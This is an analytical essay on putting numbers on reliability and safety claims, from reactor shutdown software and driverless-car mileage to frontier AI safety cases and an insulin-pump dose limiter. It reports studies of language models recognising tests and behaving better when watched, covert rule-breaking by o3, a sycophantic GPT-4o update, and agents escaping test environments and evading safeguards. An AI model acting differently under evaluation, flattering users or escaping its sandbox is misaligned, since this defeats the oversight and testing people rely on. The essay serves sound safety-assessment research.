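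The theory has trouble combining opinions. In a well-known counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh, adapted here to software, two inspectors agree that a program has exactly one fault. One is 99% sure that it is in the input code, the other is 99% sure that it is in the output code, and each gives the remaining 1% to the timer. Dempster's rule keeps only the possibilities that both inspectors consider possible and rescales them to 100%, so the result is certainty that the fault is in the timer. Researchers have proposed many other rules but have not agreed on one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods plausible for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the reasoning built on it.

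Intervals show uncertainty that single figures leave out, but they may not lead to a decision. For example, the lowest and highest doubts about the shutdown function give bounds on either side of the regulator's limit, even with a second channel. A cautious regulator would look only at the upper end, and that single number needs as much justification as any other.

### Doing without numbers

Purely qualitative judgement avoids false precision, which can do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. Graydon and Holloway add that a calculation no more accurate than a verbal judgement may be more dangerous, because readers will trust it more.

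Expressing doubt in words can also cause failures. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as contributing to a major strategic failure. Words also can't be multiplied, so "fairly reliable" and "probably perfect" can't be combined to find out whether two protection channels are enough. Littlewood and Strigini's main worry is that hostility to statistics will spread from targets such as 10⁻⁹, which testing cannot confirm, to modest ones that it can. They report that statistical testing at Sizewell B eventually demonstrated a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ with high confidence.

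### Uses that ask little of a number and uses that ask much

To identify the largest doubt, the probabilities only need to be in the right order. The estimated doubt about a proof written in good faith could be ten times too low, and the true doubt would still be the smallest. The order of the other two is less certain. If the doubt about the environment model is 12% instead of 0.5%, it exceeds the doubt about the specification, so engineers would do well to work on both.

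Showing that a system meets a threshold takes more evidence, but often less than it seems. With the conventional channel, the doubt about the verified function only has to be below 10%, so the 1.5% figure doesn't need to be exact. About 30 comparable systems with no false claims could support the 10% bound.

Testing can also make the exact size of the starting doubt less important. If the assessor assigns the rest of the probability to the system being perfect, 1,000 demands without a failure are enough to meet the limit for any starting doubt up to about 23%.

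A second channel and more tests do not help against an error they share with the proof. If such an error would cause a failure on every real demand, its probability has to be below 10⁻⁴, and the objectors are right that nobody can check this figure. A regulator should ask why the engineers think the proof, the tests and the channels share no such error, and should give those reasons more weight than the number.

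## Whether reliability assumptions hold for AI systems

The shutdown function suits reliability theory because it is a short program with one job, nobody changes it, and engineers understand the plant around it. The calculations rely on six assumptions that are much less safe to make for AI systems. The table applies them to a driverless car, an alarm that predicts pump failures and retrains nightly on new readings, and a general-purpose language model of the kind used in chatbots.

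| Assumption | Driverless car | Self-retraining pump alarm | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system does not change | Holds between software releases | Fails every night | Holds for a fixed version, if its instructions and tools also stay fixed |
| Demands come from a stable profile | Roughly holds within one city and season | Doubtful, because repairs prompted by the alarm change later readings | Fails, because people keep finding new uses |
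| Tests represent use | Holds for road miles, but simulated miles depend on the simulator | Holds only for recent tests | Doubtful, because a change of wording can change the answer |
| People recognise failures | Holds for crashes, less so for needless braking | Doubtful, because a pump repaired in time never shows whether the alarm was right | Doubtful, because a wrong answer can be convincing |
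| The system does not respond to being tested | Holds unless someone programs it to | Usually holds | Doubtful, because models can often recognise tests |
| Perfection is possible | Only for simple parts of the car | Very unlikely | Fails for a model that chooses its words at random |

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the assumptions, and they have a long record on the road.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

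In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for failure-free tests to cars, with miles in place of demands. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit, because an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

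This calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to include some of that knowledge. Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver, with a death rate no higher than *ε* = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *ε* if the assessor is right, and only just above the human rate *p* if the assessor is wrong. The number of miles without a death that gives 95% confidence in the human rate is then

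*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*),

where 19 comes from the odds of 19 to 1 that correspond to 95%. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. One who starts with 10% needs 476 million.

Once deaths have occurred, the conservative Bayesian method can need more miles than the classical one. To support a claim that the fatality rate is 20% lower than the human rate after 43 deaths, the classical method needs about 5 billion miles, while the conservative Bayesian method needs 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. The Bayesian figure is higher because the worst case now puts that 90% on a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, the lowest the assessor considers possible, and 43 deaths would be almost inconceivable at that rate.

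### What the fleet record shows now

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is very close to the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure assumes no deaths and a system that never changes. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the distance too short for a statistically significant result.

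Crashes that cause serious injury or death are common enough to compare. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is at least 86% at 95% confidence. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

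These results are strong evidence about the cars that drove those miles but weaker evidence about the next software release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would make the comparison less precise, and it relies on a separate safety case to approve each new release. Using Waymo's figure for the human rate, a single release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover that distance fairly quickly. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year at five million miles a week, and the software would probably change before then.

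The results also depend on where the cars drive. Waymo's main comparison excludes freeways, and its cities get little snow. Human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so miles in the two cities are not interchangeable. IIHS found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Even a change of season reduces the value of old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer.

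Counting failures takes judgement too. The IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from several companies and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Needless braking is harder to identify than a crash, because a car that brakes without incident may have avoided an accident. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. They also show that failure records can mislead if they omit the type of failure. Suppose a safety monitor makes one mistake after a long clean record. An assessor who doesn't know whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake may conclude that a modest amount of further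 clean operation will restore confidence, while one who knows may need a thousand times as much. If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor would practically never make that type of mistake, no amount is enough, because in the worst case the mistake means the monitor is not a good one.

### When a new version replaces an old one

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using what is known about a system's old version as a cautious starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. This matters for AI systems because companies update them often and usually have reason to think the new version is better.

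For example, suppose the old version has a 90% chance of being good, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and a 10% chance of being bad, with a pfd of 0.1. The developers then fix the most frequent failures, so that a bad version would now have a pfd of 0.01. A good version stays as it was. An assessor tests the new version on 100 demands and sees no failure:

| Prior for the new version | Expected pfd before testing | Expected pfd after 100 clean demands |
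|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from the old version | 0.0101 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Correct for the new version | 0.0011 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The borrowed prior is pessimistic before the tests, but after them it makes the new version look almost five times too good. Under that prior, a bad version has a pfd of 0.1 and would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 demands, so passing all 100 practically rules it out. But a bad new version has a 37% chance of passing, because the developers already removed the failures that tests find most easily. Passing is therefore weaker evidence that the new version is reliable.

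The gap can grow with more testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, an assessor's prior for the old version is a smooth curve with an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻³. After 100,000 demands without a failure, using this prior for the new version gives an expected pfd of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the worst case is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and no amount of testing can bring it below about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

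Doubt about an update is expensive for cars as well. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much further the next version must drive to support the same claim:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
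| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed from scratch. The assessor had direct reasons to believe that the old version met its safety target, but knows the new version only by comparison. A longer record for the old version does not always help, because after enough miles without a death, the worst case is that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

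For a language model, the comparison has to be about the particular use, and a better average score is weak evidence about that use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them noticeably more. OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, wrote that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. An assessor who had been 99% sure that the update was no worse would have been wrong, even though many users seemed to like it at first.

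A system that learns in use is updated every time it retrains. If the pump alarm has handled 3,000 demands without a failure, its average pfd over that period was below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. But if it last retrained 100 demands ago, only those 100 are direct evidence about the present version, and its pfd could be almost 3% at the same confidence level.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Language models can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

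Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

A model's awareness of being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was being evaluated, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out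 that it explained part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence recognition can remove. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, never fails a test it recognises, and is no more likely to recognise the tests it would otherwise fail. Then *n* clean tests support, at 95% confidence, a pfd in ordinary use of about

3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)].

With 3,000 tests, this bound is 10⁻³ if the model recognises none of them as tests and 10⁻² if it recognises 90%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because testers are most interested in extreme situations, which may also be the easiest to recognise as artificial. If a model recognises every test that it would otherwise fail, a record with no failures gives no bound.

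Tests can also be unrepresentative even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions in six standard benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. The models' ranking stayed much the same, but their scores fell. Benchmarks can therefore still help someone choose between models, but their scores may understate how often a model fails when users word questions in their own way.

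Extra wordings of the same question add less evidence than new questions do. A hundred versions of each of 30 questions make 3,000 tests. But if a model tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent demands, which supports an upper bound of only about 10% on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Missed failures weaken the evidence further, and the bound doubles if reviewers notice only half of the wrong answers.

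### One fault in every copy

Running many copies of one program makes evidence quicker to collect, which is why Waymo can add up the miles of all its cars. But every copy also has the same faults. Suppose the copies of a model together handle a million demands a day, with an average pfd of 10⁻³. The failures might be scattered, with about 1,000 every day. Or a rare event, such as a change to a service that all the copies use, might make every copy fail for a whole day about once in 1,000 days.

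If failures come all at once, there is a 48% chance of two years without a failure. Applying the formula for failure-free tests to those 730 million demands would suggest a pfd below about 4 × 10⁻⁹, when the long-run average is 10⁻³. The assessor should count the 730 days instead, because all the demands on one day succeed or fail together.

Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Two copies of one model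 should have even more similar errors, so having a second copy check the first one's answers adds much less protection than a second channel does in a reactor.

### Reliability without perfection

Much of the case for the shutdown function depended on the possibility that it never fails. That argument seldom applies to AI systems. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst at speed even if the software is flawless. Salako and Muhammad also rule out perfection for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. They cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six sets of images, in which every detector made errors.

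A language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random from a probability distribution. Unless its developers cut off the unlikely choices, everything in the vocabulary has some chance of being picked, so in principle any wrong answer can appear. Always picking the most likely word removes the randomness, but the resulting answer may still be wrong.

If a system can't be perfect, the problem of clustered tests returns, and a very long record without failures can lower confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao point out that a car's mistakes can cluster, for example when driving conditions suddenly change.

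### Making the assumptions hold

Engineers can respond by making narrower claims. Salako and Muhammad apply their method to a car under one set of operating conditions at a time, such as dry urban roads in daylight, at junctions with traffic lights, within a narrow range of speeds and with one software version. A claim about a language model could likewise cover only how reliably it reads the dates on one company's invoices. Testers could then draw real invoices at random and have a clerk check every answer.

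Narrow uses often have modest reliability targets too. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles on farms or industrial sites, where one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is ten times lower than this needs only about 830 failure-free miles to be 95% confident that the vehicle meets the target. But each restriction on use leaves less relevant evidence, and something has to stop people from using the system outside its limits.

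Freezing a version keeps its test results relevant. For a language model, this means freezing the instructions, search tools and filters around it as well as the model itself. But a frozen system also keeps its known faults, so engineers will eventually want to replace it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that a phased update can leave several versions in operation at once, in which case engineers also have to make sure they interact safely.

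A frozen system can still meet new kinds of demand, so its operators need to watch for them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a safety argument still hold in use. For the invoice reader, one indicator could be the share of invoices with a layout that was not in the tests. Companies do not always provide the data that such indicators require. According to IIHS, American companies have to report driverless crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

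The most promising response is to check the AI system's outputs with a simple, verified component, much as ModelPlex's monitors do for an unverified controller. In a car, the checker approves or rejects what the learned software proposes, with a safe stop as the fallback. If the checker's proof assumes nothing about the learned software, it remains valid when that software is retrained, detects that it is being tested or misinterprets an unusual request. The checker can also be simple enough to make a claim of perfection plausible.

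This works only for failures that a simple component can detect. A checker can stop a language model from spending more than a set amount, but nobody has a formal specification of good medical advice. A car's checker may also depend on learned software to recognise a pedestrian, and then it inherits that software's mistakes. Even if the checker never changes, the whole system's failure rate may change. Zhao and colleagues note that changes in the learned software also change the mistakes that the safety system has to catch.

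## Putting numbers on AI safety claims

A verified checker makes a few narrow claims about an AI system provable. Some researchers also want to assign a probability to the safety of advanced AI systems as a whole. They do not all assign it to the same event, so even if the probability given is small, a different event may still be quite likely.

### A guarantee inside a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee needs a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.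 Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The number is a probability inside the model, so anyone using it has to allow for the model being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model goes wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With one step a second and an *ε* of one in a million, this lower bound is 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days. The formula suits errors that arise by chance while the system runs, but not a mechanism that the modellers left out, because that error is present from the first step. A 1% chance of such an omission adds at most one percentage point to the doubt, however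 long the system runs.

Dalrymple led an attempt to put these ideas into practice at ARIA, a British government research agency. The £59 million programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, has changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI models, because general models were acquiring the same skills anyway, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It later dropped a planned call for projects that control physical equipment and made cybersecurity its first priority. The new director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that governments are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

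The programme's first results will therefore concern properties of software rather than the chance of a catastrophe. The larger idea still has support, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes work on systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Most of the doubt about the shutdown function also lay there.

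### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an estimate of harm that a system could calculate before each action. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is right. The highest estimate of harm on the committee is at least as high as that of the member who is right, whereas a vote could go against that member. Their method therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

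Suppose a system is considering a dose of insulin and has three theories about the patient:

| Patient's response to insulin | Probability given the data | Chance that this dose causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive | 9% | 2% |
| Extremely sensitive | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 0.87%. The method ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Setting *α* to 0.05 keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 2%, while lowering it to 0.005 keeps all three and raises the bound to 60%.

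Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's probability before any data arrived. If the true theory started at 10%, a 99% guarantee needs an *α* below 0.001, so the bound for this dose is 60%. If it started at one in a million, *α* has to be below 10⁻⁸, and the method discards hardly any theories. Nobody can know the true theory's starting probability without knowing which theory is true. The guarantee also does not hold if the true theory is missing from the list.

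They tested the method in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and a payoff that is too large causes a fatal explosion. With a small *α*, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With *α* near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Limiting the risk of each action can still allow a lot of harm over time. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 actions would be 93%.

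Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead put a number on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. In their argument, this probability depends on how rare dangerous predictors are among those that fit the training target equally well, and on how much training favours the dangerous ones. For illustration, if one predictor in 10¹² were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more likely, the probability would be 10⁻⁹.

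Neither figure comes from measurement. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and that training would not favour such predictors because it never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. They acknowledge that this property of the training is difficult to certify from the system's behaviour. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. A probability of 10⁻⁹ would therefore be compatible with a high chance of harm by any of those routes. The exclusions matter in practice because LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the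 world from AI*, is a guardrail for other companies' models.

### Confidence in a safety argument

Researchers can also estimate the probability that a safety argument is right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to do this for the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. One small part of the argument is that the developer could respond to a new type of AI-enabled attack within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to take the system offline.

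The example assigns confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to these three steps, and further confidences to four supporting claims. Multiplying all seven gives about 20%, while adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. An assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven to be 95% confident in this part alone. According to the paper, that is likely to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future.

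They suggest getting the individual figures from language models acting as a panel of experts. Others could then reproduce the estimates, but the estimates could still be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that agreement within such a panel would be weak evidence that an estimate is right.

### What developers and regulators publish

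Developers have mostly stated capability thresholds in words. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the safety levels that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2023, one of which covers systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with tools such as search engines. More recently, the forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's document for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists two thresholds for automating AI research as "not reached". This verdict about the model's capabilities does not include a probability that the verdict is wrong, or that a model below the threshold causes harm.

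FutureSearch gives a probability of about 31% that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of these thresholds before the end of 2027. People will be able to check that forecast, but it is about a company's announcement rather than harm.

Britain's nuclear regulator can compare a claimed probability of failure with a stated limit, but Britain has no such limit for advanced AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable and to answer to Parliament for the decision.

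One reason for the gap is that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for Parliament. Another is that the most advanced AI has no equivalent of the safety standards for cars and aircraft (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*), so its developers have to decide for themselves how much safety work is enough.

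### A learned controller behind a dose limiter

Ammann lists medical-device controllers among the systems that formal methods might eventually cover. Suppose a person with diabetes wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a learned controller proposes a dose every five minutes. A small verified program, the limiter, reduces any dose that would take the total for the past two hours above a limit set by a doctor. Too much insulin can quickly cause unconsciousness or death, and too little can also kill, though usually more slowly.

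The theorem is that the limiter never approves more than the limit in any two hours, whatever the controller proposes. An assessor might compare two claims, the first about the limit (while the hardware works) and the second about one patient's health over a year:

| Source of doubt | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is unsound | 0.01% | 0.14% |
| The limiter's specification is wrong | 0.3% | 4.6% |
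| The clock, dose record or compiled program differs from the proof's model | 0.1% | 1% |
| Total for "no dose above the limit" | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| The limit is too high for the patient that day | 0.5% | 5% |
| A sensor error leads to a harmful dose within the limit | 0.5% | 5% |
| The patient gets too little insulin | 1% | 10% |
| Total for "this patient is not seriously harmed" | 2.4% | 26% |

The proof figures are the earlier estimates for a proof written in good faith and for one written by an AI system rewarded for getting its proofs accepted. The specification figures use the same fault rates and checks as the shutdown function, but for one short piece instead of several. The other four rows are guesses, included only to show the arithmetic.

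The proof does not reduce the last three doubts. Exercise or illness can make a normally safe dose dangerous. If the sensor reads too high, the controller may give insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already low. A blocked tube or a limiter that withholds a needed dose can leave the patient without insulin. Even if the limiter were certain to work, the doubt about harm would fall only to 2% in the favourable case and 20% in the unfavourable one.

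The gap widens when many people use the pump. Every pump runs the same limiter, so the doubt about "no dose above the limit" is the same for 1,000 patients as for one. But sensor errors and illnesses happen to patients separately. If each patient had a 2% chance of serious harm from those causes in a year, the chance that none of the 1,000 was harmed would be about two in a billion. The claim "no patient is harmed" would almost certainly be false, so the manufacturer should claim a low rate of harm instead.

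A lower limit makes overdoses less likely but can make the pump more dangerous overall. At the extreme, a limit of zero would satisfy the theorem but give the patient no insulin. Suppose lowering the limit reduced the chance that it is too high from 0.5% to 0.1%, but raised the chance of too little insulin from 1% to 2%. In the favourable case, the total would rise from 2.4% to 3.0%.

A more ambitious proof could include the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where people are too complex to predict, the world model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier must check them all. For the pump, the set might include any meal up to a certain size at any time of day. A larger set makes the model more likely to be right, but it also limits the controller to doses that are safe even if the patient eats nothing, and those doses may be too small for someone who has just had dinner.

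Manufacturers can replace most of the guesses with data. If 300 patients used the pump for a year and none was seriously harmed, the yearly rate of serious harm would be below 1% at 95% confidence, provided later patients resemble those in the trial.

### From a dose limit to "no catastrophe"

For a general-purpose agent, an AI system that can write software, send messages and spend money, the claim is "this agent causes no catastrophe". If a verified program limits what the agent can spend, the doubt about the program's proof is as small as it was for the pump, but most of the evidence for estimating the other terms is no longer available.

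The fault rates for specifications came from short programming exercises, and nobody knows how many pieces a definition of catastrophe would need. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a rule against giving harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Developers could substitute something measurable for harm, but a measure that works well in ordinary conditions can fail once a capable system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand such optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend.

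The agent's environment model also has to cover far more. The pump's model needs to include a body, a sensor and some meals, while the agent's needs to include people, markets, other AI systems and whatever new situations the agent creates. Yu (2026) notes in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, so nobody can infer safety from a model's accuracy alone.

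Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI system could reliably carry out a complex and catastrophic plan only if the world were predictable enough for such plans to work, so an adequate model must be possible. But it does not follow that people could build or check that model. A safety guarantee also has to cover every plan, while the agent needs only one to succeed. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

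The record of comparable cases is also much weaker. Even if 300 earlier agents had caused no catastrophe, that would support a bound of 1% only if the new agent resembled them, and developers release new agents largely because they can do more than earlier ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports lesser failures, in which AI agents have escaped from test environments, got into government systems and evaded safeguards. Counting such incidents could help put a number on a claim like "this agent stays in its test environment", but nobody knows what share of escapes would end in catastrophe.

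| Term | Pump with dose limiter | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Data on errors in proof checkers | The same data, for whatever part someone has verified |
| Specification of harm | Doctors can define and recognise serious harm | No agreed definition, and substitutes may fail under pressure |
| Environment model | Trials can test it | It includes society and events without precedent |
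| Comparable cases | Earlier pumps and their patients | Less capable agents, and no catastrophe to learn from |

Without evidence about one of these terms, an assessor has to allow for up to 100% doubt about it, and the sum then guarantees nothing. The method cannot rule out a catastrophe in that case, but this is not evidence that one is likely.

When a safety claim is narrower, more of the evidence for it still applies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Claims about these systems are similar to "no dose above the limit". Each safeguard blocks only one route to a catastrophe.

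### The case for and against such numbers

Rough numbers can still help people compare designs. If two versions of the pump differ only in their sensors, errors in the other estimates affect both versions equally. People can also use the numbers to identify the largest doubt, as with the shutdown function. For the pump, the largest doubt is that it may deliver too little insulin, although the theorem is about delivering too much.

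Numbers can also make developers more accountable. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticize current AI assessments for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. A developer who has to put a figure on each assumption has to write the assumption down, and outsiders can then ask where the figure came from. Dalrymple and colleagues add that once developers provide such figures, society can set a limit, such as a maximum number of serious accidents per year. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that credible numbers were hard to produce, but argues that the effort of producing them improved the safety case.

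The main danger is false precision. The pump's 2.4% looks like a measurement, and any single figure for the agent would hide the fact that several terms are not based on data.

A required threshold makes this worse, because it gives developers a reason to leave doubts out. Suppose a company needs 95% confidence and has an argument with seven parts, each carrying 1% doubt. The doubts add up to 7%, which leaves 93% confidence and fails the threshold. If the company deletes two parts, confidence rises to 95%, although the system is no safer. The method applied in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also lets assessors raise a thorough argument's low score by hand, which gives a company with a launch date another way to reach the threshold.

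Outside reviewers can limit this manipulation if they can add doubts to the list and challenge the figures. They may also find problems that insiders miss. The same paper cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. At present such reviews depend largely on developers' cooperation, and the parliamentary committee lists the lack of independent verification as one of its ten gaps.

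A regulator could reasonably set a numerical limit on serious harm from the pump, because a trial can show whether the pump meets it. No one can yet check an estimate of the probability that a general-purpose agent causes a catastrophe, so a limit on that probability would mostly reward developers for reporting low numbers. Until such estimates can be checked, a regulator would learn more by requiring developers to list all their assumptions, give any evidence for each, and state which have none.
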